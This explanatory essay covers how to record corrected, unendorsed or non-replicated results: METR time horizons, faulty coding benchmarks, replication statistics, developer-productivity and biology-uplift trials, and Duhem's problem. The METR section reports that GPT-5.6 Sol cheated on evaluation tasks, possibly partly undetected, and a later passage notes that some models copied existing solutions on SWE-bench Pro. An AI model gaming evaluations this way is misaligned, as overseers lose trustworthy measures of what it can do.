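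| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR wanted to know how well the model could do these tasks within the rules, but its data on the disputed attempts don't show this. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could never have succeeded honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the remaining attempts, which is doubtful, since a model may be most likely to cheat when its honest work is failing.

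Leaving them out also removed all the data for several long tasks, which are needed to locate where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. That explains the absurd upper limit of 11,400 hours. This is nearly six years of full-time human work at METR's figure of 167 working hours a month, and no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

The true value could be below the range of 11.3 to 270 hours, because METR can only reclassify the cheating it detects. Any cheating attempt it missed counts as a success in all three rows and raises even the lowest figure.

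If METR had followed its usual method and published only the 11.3-hour estimate, it would have looked like an ordinary result slightly below that of Opus 4.6. Publishing only the highest figure would have suggested a leap of more than twentyfold. Publishing all three shows that the estimate depends on the scoring rule. METR stated that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement, which implies that readers should not plot them. Its general policy is to publish a horizon once it has one "that we can stand behind", and it did not have such an estimate in this case.

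If METR had published nothing, people could not have quoted 11.3 hours without the warning, but outsiders would not have learned how badly the suite works on a model like this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports METR's view that the result was not robust and leaves out the hours. Omitting them is safe for casual readers but hides how far apart the readings were.

METR still had to judge what the model could do, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This is a reasonable way to reach a safety judgement. But nobody can cite that judgement as evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it. The record should also include the requirement that OpenAI approve METR's post before publication.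 METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

For a case like this, the log needs an entry with the status "no endorsed value", the three readings and the rule behind each. The trend line gets no new point. A related entry covers readings beyond an instrument's range. On 8 May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A record can log such a reading as "above 16 hours" but should not treat 20 hours and 40 hours as different results.

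### Broken problems in coding tests

METR's difficulties with Sol concerned the model's attempts, but the problems in a test can also be faulty. SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model has to write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so scores could understate models' abilities. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems for OpenAI, with three engineers on each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, the test described earlier.

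Even this review missed many faults, since the audit described earlier found faults in 82 of 138 problems (59.4%). The most common fault OpenAI reports, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required details of one particular solution.

The direction of the bias depends on the fault:

| Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The test rejects correct solutions | Too low |
| The description leaves out something the test requires | Too low |
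| The stored answer is wrong | Too low |
| The test accepts wrong solutions | Too high |
| The model has seen the solution, or can look it up | Too high |

When a test wrongly rejects correct work, strong models lose the most points. If 82 of 500 problems are impossible to pass, a model that can solve 90% of problems will score about 75%, and one that can solve 40% will score about 33%. The first loses 15 points and the second loses 7, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is. Progress near the top of such a test can seem to stall even though models are still improving.

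In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Where the stored answer was wrong, only a model good enough to find the right answer would have lost marks. Scores on the 50 problems and on the 43 belong in separate series, like scores on METR's two suites.

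### Why the 59.4% does not describe the whole test

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that 59.4% of them were faulty. That is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, and applying the 59.4% rate to all 500, which would give about 297 faulty problems, is not justified. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and broken tests are concentrated in that group because they cause failures.

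Those 362 problems probably include few whose tests reject correct solutions, because o3 passed them consistently. But they could include many whose tests accept wrong solutions, or whose solutions the model has memorised. Such problems look easy, so an audit of often-failed problems tends to miss these faults, which raise scores, and to find the ones that lower them. A laboratory whose own models take the test has reason to be content with that, although OpenAI did look for memorised solutions separately and reported them.

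Engineers could estimate how many of the other 362 problems are faulty by checking a small random sample. If they checked 60 and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 362, or about 18 problems, were faulty. The total number of faulty problems would then be between 82 and roughly 100, or 16% to 20% of the test.

The same point affects the comparison with SWE-bench Pro, the replacement test, in which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken. That estimate refers to the whole public set, which has 731 tasks according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so it should be compared with the 16% of Verified that is known to be faulty, not with the 59.4%. The real share for Verified could be higher, but on present evidence the replacement had more broken tasks than the test it replaced.

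A forum user had independently reached a similar view. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the user reports judging 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and telling the benchmark's maintainers, who did not reply. This is one person's unreviewed work, but the estimate is of the same order as OpenAI's, and the user checked the whole set from the start.

After its audit, OpenAI announced that it was "retracting our previous recommendation". It could not withdraw the scores that others had produced on Pro, so each organisation had to decide what to do with its own. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, had adopted Pro for its public dashboard. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It did so because some models had copied existing solutions instead of working out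 their own, which raises scores.

Pro's scores therefore contain errors in both directions, and nobody has published the net effect. A model that scored 60% might have a correct score above or below that, so adding a fixed number of points to every score won't correct them. The entry for faulty problems should list each one, its type of fault and the direction of its bias, as well as how the auditors chose which problems to check. Anyone who has kept the models' answers can then regrade them. The entry should record the withdrawn recommendation on a separate line from any withdrawn scores.

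### A specimen correction entry

The entry below covers the correction to Opus 4.6's horizon. It contains what METR's one-line update left out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure and version | METR 50% time horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Old value | About 14.5 hours (95% interval 6 to 98), published 20 February 2026 |
| New value | 11 h 59 min (95% interval 5.3 to 66), from 3 March 2026 |
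| Type of change | Analysis error. The tasks and the model are the same |
| Cause | A penalty on steep slopes made every success curve too flat |
| Direction | 50% horizons too high for strong models and too low for weak ones; 80% horizons generally too low |
| Other values affected | All Time Horizon 1.1 values from before 3 March 2026, including the table of 29 January |
| Still uncertain | Most reasonable alternative methods give a lower value, some of them by 30% to 40% |
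| Forecasts to check again | Any with a threshold between 12 and 14.5 hours that someone resolved with the old value |
| Old value still readable | Yes, marked "superseded", with a link to this entry |

The "type of change" field matters most to a reader in a hurry because it shows whether to replace the old value. For a new set of tasks, it would read "new instrument", and the old value would stay valid under its own version number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would read "no endorsed value", and the "new value" field would read "none".

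### Forecasts that named the faulty measure

When a forecast uses a measure that later proves faulty, the judge should score the forecast by the soundest available version of that measure. If no version gives a single value, the judge should work out the range of values consistent with the evidence. The forecast is a hit or a miss if the whole range falls on one side of the threshold, and void if the threshold lies inside the range. This rule must apply to apparent successes as well as failures.

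When an estimate is corrected for an analysis error, the corrected value is the soundest one to use for scoring forecasts. For example, a forecast made in January that the longest horizon would pass 14 hours by the end of March 2026 would have looked right on 20 February and wrong on 3 March. It would count as a miss, because Opus 4.6 still had the longest horizon on 20 March and METR added no new model until 10 April. A forecast that METR would *announce* a value above 14 hours would still be a hit, because METR announced one.

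If the tasks have changed, the judge should ask for a run on the old version, if one is still possible. Otherwise, the new version can settle the forecast only if the known differences between the versions could not change the verdict. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by keeping an old evaluation usable until the forecasts based on it come due. OpenAI did not do this for its GPT-5.5 predictions. When it released the model, it estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content in use. It then changed its simulation method so much that the later figures were not comparable, and it acknowledges that this made it "infeasible to fairly validate" the estimates. It promises to prioritize such checks in future.

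METR endorses none of its readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, so the judge has to score forecasts against the full range. A forecast of at least 4 hours is a hit, because the lower of the two intervals METR gave starts at 5 hours and the reading without an interval is over 270 hours. A forecast of at least 24 hours is void, because 24 lies between the readings. For a test with faulty problems, the judge can regrade the saved answers or calculate the highest and lowest scores the faults allow, as with the invented coding test and its 82 bad problems.

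One forecast ran into most of these problems within six months. On 14 January 2026, the METR employee who writes Planned Obsolescence predicted what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a value below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Two weeks later, METR changed the tasks. It corrected the curve fitting in March and declared readings above 16 hours unreliable in May. It then tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could not endorse any value for that model. By early March, the writer had already raised the guess to over 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

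The forecast is still open, and METR may produce a suite with longer tasks. If it doesn't, and the best reliable measurement in December is "above 16 hours", the judge can say that the result exceeded the 15-hour mark, but the question of whether it was above or below the 24-hour median will be void. The forecaster could have foreseen part of this in January, when the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Before publishing a threshold, a forecaster should check that the instrument can measure values on both sides of it.

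## Recording a study result that does not replicate

METR found its curve-fitting mistake by rechecking results it already had. A repeat study produces new results, which may differ from the old ones even if neither study contains a mistake. Anyone who records a non-replication therefore needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) cites a review that catalogued 50 ways of measuring replicability, and the choice of measure can change whether a result counts as replicated.

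### Five tests of one repeat

Suppose a laboratory tests 28 people and finds a correlation of 0.40 between how long they sleep and how well they remember a list of words. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.67. A second laboratory repeats the study with 103 people and gets 0.05, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.24.

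| Test | Applied to the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Significance of the repeat | The repeat's interval includes zero | Not replicated |
| Overlap of the intervals | Both contain the values from 0.03 to 0.24 | Replicated |
| Original estimate inside the repeat's interval | 0.40 is above 0.24 | Not replicated |
| Prediction interval | 0.05 lies between −0.01 and 0.70 | Replicated |
| Small telescopes | 0.05 is significantly below 0.30 | Not replicated |

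A result is usually called statistically significant if, when there is no effect, chance would produce a result at least as far from zero less than 5% of the time. Checking whether the repeat is significant is simple, but it ignores how far its estimate is from the original one. Alongi and colleagues point out that two repeats with nearly identical estimates can get opposite verdicts if one falls just short of the cutoff.

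A repeat can also miss the significance cutoff when the original was right. If the original only just reached significance and its estimate was exactly correct, half the repeats of the same size will come out lower by chance and fail. According to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), a just-significant finding in experimental economics has only about a one-in-four chance of replicating, probably because findings that barely pass the cutoff tend to overstate the effect.

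Checking whether two studies' confidence intervals overlap is too lenient a test of replication. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error. If the studies are equally precise, their intervals overlap until the estimates are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of about 2.8 is already statistically significant.

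Checking whether the original estimate falls inside the repeat's interval errs the other way, because it ignores chance error in the original. With 28 people in the original study and 103 in the repeat, this test would reject a sound original about 38% of the time.

The prediction interval allows for chance error in both studies. Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, first convert each correlation r to z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a nearly normal distribution. If both studies measured the same true correlation, the repeat's z should fall inside this range 95% of the time:

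z₁ ± 1.96 √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

Here z₁ is the original study's converted correlation, and n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. In the example, z₁ is 0.42 and the square root is 0.22. Converting the limits back to correlations gives −0.01 to 0.70.

A repeat that found a correlation of exactly zero would therefore have counted as a success. The test's main weakness, which *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes, is that the more uncertain the original finding, the harder it is for any repeat to contradict it. In that project, 58% of 97 positive effects passed the test, even though the typical repeat effect was 85% smaller than the original.

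Simonsohn's *Small Telescopes* asks instead whether the original study could have detected the effect that the repeat found. The test compares the repeat's result with the effect size that would have given the original a 33% chance of a significant result. In the example, that is a correlation of about 0.30, and the repeat's 0.05 is significantly lower. If sleep does affect memory, the effect is probably too small for a study of 28 people to detect reliably. The method also distinguishes a repeat like this from one that is "too noisy" to tell. As a rule of thumb, the repeat needs about 2.5 times as many participants as the original, or 70 people here.

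The 33% figure is arbitrary, however, and failing this test is stronger evidence against the original study than against the effect. If the true correlation were 0.15, the effect would be real and might matter, but a large enough repeat would still count as a failure to replicate the original.

### The 2015 psychology project: 36% or 77%

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Fabry and Fischer (2015), in *Replication*, report that the teams used the original materials and consulted the original researchers. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were half as large on average.

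The press mostly reported the 36%. Leek and colleagues then applied the prediction interval to the 92 studies that had usable figures. They counted 70 repeats inside the interval and two above it, and put the share inside or above at 77%. (It is really 78%, and the abstract of the published version, *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016), describes all 77% as within the interval.)

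Interpreting either figure requires knowing what perfect repeats would have scored. Leek and colleagues simulated perfect repeats of 73 of the studies, and between 66% and 89% came out significant. *P in the right place* puts the expected share at 92%, based on the repeats' average statistical power (their chance of detecting the original effect). Both calculations assume that the original estimates were accurate. The 36% is far below both benchmarks. The 77% is also low, because 20 of the 92 repeats fell below the interval, when only two or three should have done so by chance.

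Both tests show many more disagreements than chance can explain. They give different counts of failed findings because many of the original studies were so small that their prediction intervals ruled out very little. A replication result that falls within such a wide interval is consistent with the original, but it is only weak evidence for the original finding.

Larger repeats do not settle whether a result replicates. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in 2026, covers 274 claims, and the typical repeat had a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect. By the significance test, 55.1% of the claims replicated, but the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen measures. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, concludes from simulations based on the same project that one original study and one repeat of typical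 size often provide too little information for a definite verdict.

An outcome record should therefore give both estimates with their intervals and name the test, so that readers who prefer another test can apply it. Researchers repeating a study should also choose the test in advance. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, note that the prediction interval depends only on the original result and the two sample sizes, so researchers can publish it before collecting data for the repeat, and it then works like a forecast's resolution criteria.

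A successful repeat has limits of its own. Alongi and colleagues observe that two estimates can agree because both studies made the same error.

### METR's early-2025 study of developers

All these tests assume that the two studies measured the same thing. METR's studies of software developers show what happens when that is doubtful.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, typically with over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Most used the code editor Cursor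 Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The study measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. AI had made the developers slower. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

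The +19% comes from a regression that adjusts for task difficulty. The raw averages give +34%, but by chance the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. Anyone comparing this study with a later one needs to know which figure they are using.

### The late-2025 study and the missing tasks

In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It again randomised each task and collected over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports a change in time of −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

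By then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they were holding some tasks back. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks biases the study toward finding that AI makes little difference. Another problem was that one participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

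METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. It thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay, but the two changed together, so METR cannot separate their effects with this data. Time was also harder to record, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

METR calls the new data an "unreliable signal" of the current effect and "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown. It believes the missing tasks and people make the measured speedup smaller than the real one.

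An outside analysis of METR's public data by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives some support for this. It estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The overall speedup rises from 6% in the data as collected to about 20% if half the potential data were missing and would have shown larger gains. The 20% figure is rough, because TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speedup.

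People's own estimates of how much time they save are too unreliable to replace a measurement. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. In the early-2025 study, developers had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

### Comparing the two studies

Percentage changes are awkward to subtract, since a 19% increase followed by a 19% decrease doesn't return to the starting point. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio solves this. If METR's intervals are the usual 95% ones, dividing an interval's width on the log scale by 3.92 gives the standard error.

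| Group | Change in time | Log of the ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | 0.174 | 0.079 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −0.198 | 0.144 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −0.041 | 0.063 |

To test whether two results differ, divide the gap between them by its own standard error. Researchers repeating sports science experiments used a test of this kind in *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*. For the returning developers,

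z = (0.174 + 0.198) / √(0.079² + 0.144²) = 2.3

and for the new ones z is 2.1. Both exceed 1.96, so each difference is significant at the 5% level. Overlap would have given the wrong impression here, because all three intervals contain the values from +2% to +9%.

The z of 2.3 is only approximate, because the formula assumes independent samples and the returning developers took part in both studies. If those who gained least from AI in early 2025 also tended to gain least later, the two results are positively correlated and the true z is higher. It would be about 2.6 with a correlation of 0.3, and about 2.0 with a correlation of −0.3. The calculation also compares all 16 original developers with only the 10 who returned. METR has published both datasets, so someone could calculate the early result for those 10 alone.

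The two z values are not separate confirmations, because both use the same early estimate. If that estimate was too high by chance, both gaps are too large. The returning and new developers differ by only about one standard error, which is little evidence of a real difference.

### Why the later result does not refute the earlier one

When two studies differ significantly, something other than chance probably separates them. Several changes could explain the difference here. By late 2025 many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The new recruits brought smaller and newer projects, on which Becker and colleagues had already said AI might save a lot of time. The tasks had also changed, because developers were choosing which ones to submit.

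Becker and colleagues had also warned that future models might speed up developers "in this exact setting". Their claim was about the tools of February to June 2025, so a speedup with later tools does not contradict it. A replication would have to give similar developers the old tools, the old pay and similar tasks. Even then it would be imperfect, because developers have had more practice with AI since.

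The known bias cannot explain the gap. If developers had submitted the missing tasks, the late-2025 results would probably have shown a larger speedup, even further from +19%. But the bias makes the size of the gap unreliable, so −18% and −4% are poor estimates of how much AI speeds up developers now.

None of this shows that the early result was right. It came from 16 people, its interval nearly reaches zero, and no one has repeated it under the same conditions. Neither study supports the claim that present AI tools slow programmers down.

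Readers can also get the relationship between the studies wrong in the other direction. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". In fact it went from +19% to −18%. An entry that puts the two studies side by side makes this kind of mistake easier to catch:

| Field | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
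|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Change in time per task when developers may use AI | Same |
| Tools | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Later tools, including coding agents |
| People | 16 experienced developers on large, mature projects | 10 of the 16, and 47 new developers on more varied projects |
| Tasks | 246 | Over 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Result | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%). New: −4% (−15% to +9%) |
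| Known bias | None with a clear direction | 30% to 50% of developers held tasks back, and others declined to join. Speedup probably understated |
| Difference from early 2025 | – | z of about 2.3 (returning; samples not independent) and 2.1 (new) |
| Relation | Original | Non-replication under changed conditions. Does not refute the original |
| Status | Stands for early-2025 tools; not repeated under the same conditions | Published, but METR does not rely on the size of the effect |

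The "relation" field is separate from "status" because a non-replication does not by itself change the standing of the original. Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how far it should lower their confidence in the original, based on how likely each explanation for the non-replication was beforehand.

### A biology trial with nine successes

A single study can produce the same confusion if readers take "no significant difference" to mean "no effect". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kinds of work involved in producing a virus. They gave 153 participants eight weeks in a laboratory and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't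 know which group they came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

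Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, by their calculation. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

They then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit is again 2.62 by coincidence.) The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But they chose to fit the model after seeing how few people had finished, so its result needs its own line, marked as post hoc. The estimate is a good reason to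 run a bigger trial, but not to announce a 40% improvement.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is slightly overstated, because the main result is consistent with a doubling, which most people would call substantial.

Whether the experts' forecasts for the trial were wrong depends on which number is recorded. They forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecast for success with AI was clearly wrong, since the observed rate was 5.2%. But the two forecasts also imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial did not settle whether that was right, because the ratio lies inside the trial's interval.

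| Claim | Result | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises completion of the three core tasks (preregistered) | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) | Not shown; a doubling not ruled out |
| AI raises success on a typical task (post hoc) | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | Hypothesis for a new trial |
| 27% of the AI group will finish (forecast) | 5.2% | Miss |
| AI will make success 2.25 times as likely (implied by the forecasts) | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) | Not settled |

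The log should also record that, after the study ended, the researchers cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level. They did so before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have known which group the change would help.

The 2026 trial did not exclude the possibility that AI doubles novices' success, so a future trial with newer models could find a doubling without contradicting it. Reports may well say that the later trial failed to replicate the 2026 one, and by the significance test they would be right. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the 2026 trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

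### Researchers who doubt their own findings

The researcher who produced a result is often the first to suspect that it won't replicate, but rarely has anywhere to record the suspicion. A retraction may be too strong, and a correction needs a corrected value. The Loss-of-Confidence Project, set up by psychologists, offered something in between. Its 2021 report, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, contains 13 signed statements in which researchers explain why they no longer believe one of their own published findings. Contributors had to name a problem with the method or the theory and accept responsibility for it, so another team's failure to get the same result was not enough.

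That condition makes the statements useful, because only the original researchers can reveal that they tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Readers then know which of the researchers' other papers to check. A statement that others could not repeat the result would add nothing to the published repeat. The project relied on volunteers, though, so its 13 statements can't be used to estimate how many findings deserve one. The people with the most to disclose may also be the least likely to come forward.

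METR's notice about its late-2025 study resembles these statements, except that METR published its doubts with the data instead of years later. METR gave the raw estimates, explained what was wrong with them and said in which direction they were probably biased. When authors lose confidence in a study, its entry should contain the same information, with the date and the names of those who share the doubt, since co-authors may disagree.

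Researchers could misuse such statements to disown results they dislike. One check is whether the stated flaw would have worried them as much if the result had been the opposite. METR's main reason passes this check, because developers were holding tasks back regardless of the estimate. METR also cites its conversations with developers as evidence that the real speedup is larger. That argument deserves more caution, because developers were so wrong about their own speed in early 2025.

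## How much a failed prediction counts against the theory behind it

When a forecast fails and nobody disputes the measurement, readers have to decide how much less to believe the theory behind it. The invented forecaster had a theory that models were improving quickly, and so expected some model to reach 70% on a coding test. The best score was 55%. But the prediction also assumed that the test accepts correct solutions, and that laboratories would run their best models on it with sensible settings. These are auxiliary assumptions, meaning things other than the theory that must be true for the prediction to follow.

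### Duhem's argument

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, set out the resulting problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). His argument has four steps:

1. A theory predicts an observation only together with auxiliary assumptions.
2. The predicted observation does not occur.
3. So the theory and the assumptions cannot all be true.
4. Nothing in the first three steps identifies which of them is false.

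One of Duhem's examples was the speed of light. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's measurements in 1850 showed that it travels more slowly in water. Many physicists took this as proof that light is a wave. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted a group of claims taken together, including claims about how water attracts the particles, and that someone could still hold that light consists of particles and change the other claims.

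Duhem's four steps don't prove that nobody can ever show a theory to be mistaken, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. It would follow only if the auxiliary assumptions were impossible to check separately, which the steps don't establish. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) distinguishes the logical problem, in which we know only that the prediction failed, from the epistemic one, in which we also have reasons to trust some assumptions more than others. Scientists nearly always face the epistemic problem, and they routinely solve it.

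The third step is weaker for probability forecasts, because a forecast can fail even when the theory and the assumptions are all true. Anyone judging the failure then has to consider bad luck as a possible cause, along with the theory and the instrument.

### Popper and Lakatos on rescuing a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should be willing to give up a theory when its predictions fail. He knew they could always save it by changing an auxiliary assumption, so in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he proposed a rule against ad hoc changes, those made only to save the theory. Under this rule, a change is acceptable only if it makes the whole set of claims easier to test. For example, blaming a failed prediction on an "unfair" coding test breaks the rule because the complaint is too vague to check. It would be acceptable to say that the test rejects correct solutions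 that use a different function name, since an engineer can check whether it does.

*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper's approach against Duhem on similar grounds. Scientists can also test auxiliary assumptions and give more trust to those that have survived hard tests.

Two episodes from astronomy show that Popper's rule doesn't settle whether a failed prediction should be blamed on the theory or on another assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was off the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as evidence that a hypothesis introduced to save a theory can lead to a discovery. Le Verrier later proposed that unseen matter closer to the Sun also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers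 searched there for a planet, which they named Vulcan, but never found one. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

Popper's rule allowed both of Le Verrier's proposals because both were testable. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos added that a change should yield new predictions, some of which should succeed. Only the Neptune proposal meets this requirement. Lakatos applied it to a series of changes, which he called a research programme. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters protect, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to alter. It is progressive while the alterations keep predicting new facts successfully, and it degenerates when they only explain away failures.

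An excuse can be judged by testing what it predicts. METR explained the small speedups in its second developer study by saying that people held back tasks suited to AI. If that explanation is right, a study that prevents this will find larger speedups.

Lakatos's standard has no deadline, though. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. According to Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Lakatos conceded that any hard core can be defended "progressively". A sufficiently inventive supporter can keep finding changes that produce a successful prediction somewhere. Neither philosopher's rule gives a number, so a reader who thought a theory 70% likely before the failure can't use either rule to work out how likely it is while the argument continues.

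### One failure, one theory and one instrument

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a failed prediction counts against the theory behind it. Belief in each possible explanation of the failure should be proportional to how probable the explanation was beforehand, multiplied by how probable it made the observed result. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) applies the rule to cases in which scientists can test hypotheses only in combination, and calculates how belief in each one should change.

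Suppose a theory (H) has a 0.70 probability of being true and, independently, the measuring instrument has a 0.60 probability of being sound (A). If the theory is true and the instrument is sound, the prediction still has a 0.05 chance of failing through bad luck. If the instrument is sound but the theory is false, the chance of failure is 0.90. If the instrument is faulty, the chance of failure is 0.50, whether or not the theory is true.

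| Case | Before | Chance of failure | Before × chance | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, instrument sound | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| Theory true, instrument faulty | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.37 |
| Theory false, instrument sound | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.42 |
| Theory false, instrument faulty | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.16 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.383, the overall chance of a failure, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. The theory is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is

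P(H | failure) = (0.021 + 0.140) / 0.383 = 0.42

The same calculation for the instrument uses the first and third rows, and gives 0.48. Readers should now have less confidence in both.

Someone who ignores the failure will leave the theory at 0.70. Someone who treats it as a clean refutation, a failure that can be charged to the theory alone, will assume that the instrument is sound and use only the first and third rows. That gives 0.021 / 0.183, or 0.115. (It isn't zero because the theory's supporters may simply have been unlucky.)

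If an audit finds the instrument faulty, the theory's probability returns to 0.70, because in this example a faulty instrument's results don't depend on whether the theory is true. If the audit finds the instrument sound, the probability falls to 0.115. Before the failure, the same audit would not have changed anyone's view of the theory.

The audit has a 52% chance of returning the theory's probability to 0.70 and a 48% chance of lowering it to 0.115. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the current 0.42 (0.48 × 0.115 + 0.52 × 0.70). So a forecaster who asks for an audit should not expect it to raise the theory's probability on average. A forecaster who is sure in advance that the audit will help has either given the wrong probabilities or chosen an auditor who will favor the theory.

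### How the answer depends on the inputs

Readers who start with different numbers will reach different conclusions from the same failure. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others.

| Change | Theory after the failure | Instrument after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Instrument starts at 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Instrument starts at 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Theory starts at 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
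| Faulty instrument gives a failure 95% of the time | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Faulty instrument gives a failure 10% of the time | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Chance of failure is only 0.20 if the theory is false and the instrument sound | 0.63 | 0.22 |

In practice, the starting probability for the instrument causes the most trouble, because a forecaster who chooses it after the failure can set the theory's probability anywhere between 0.115 and 0.70.

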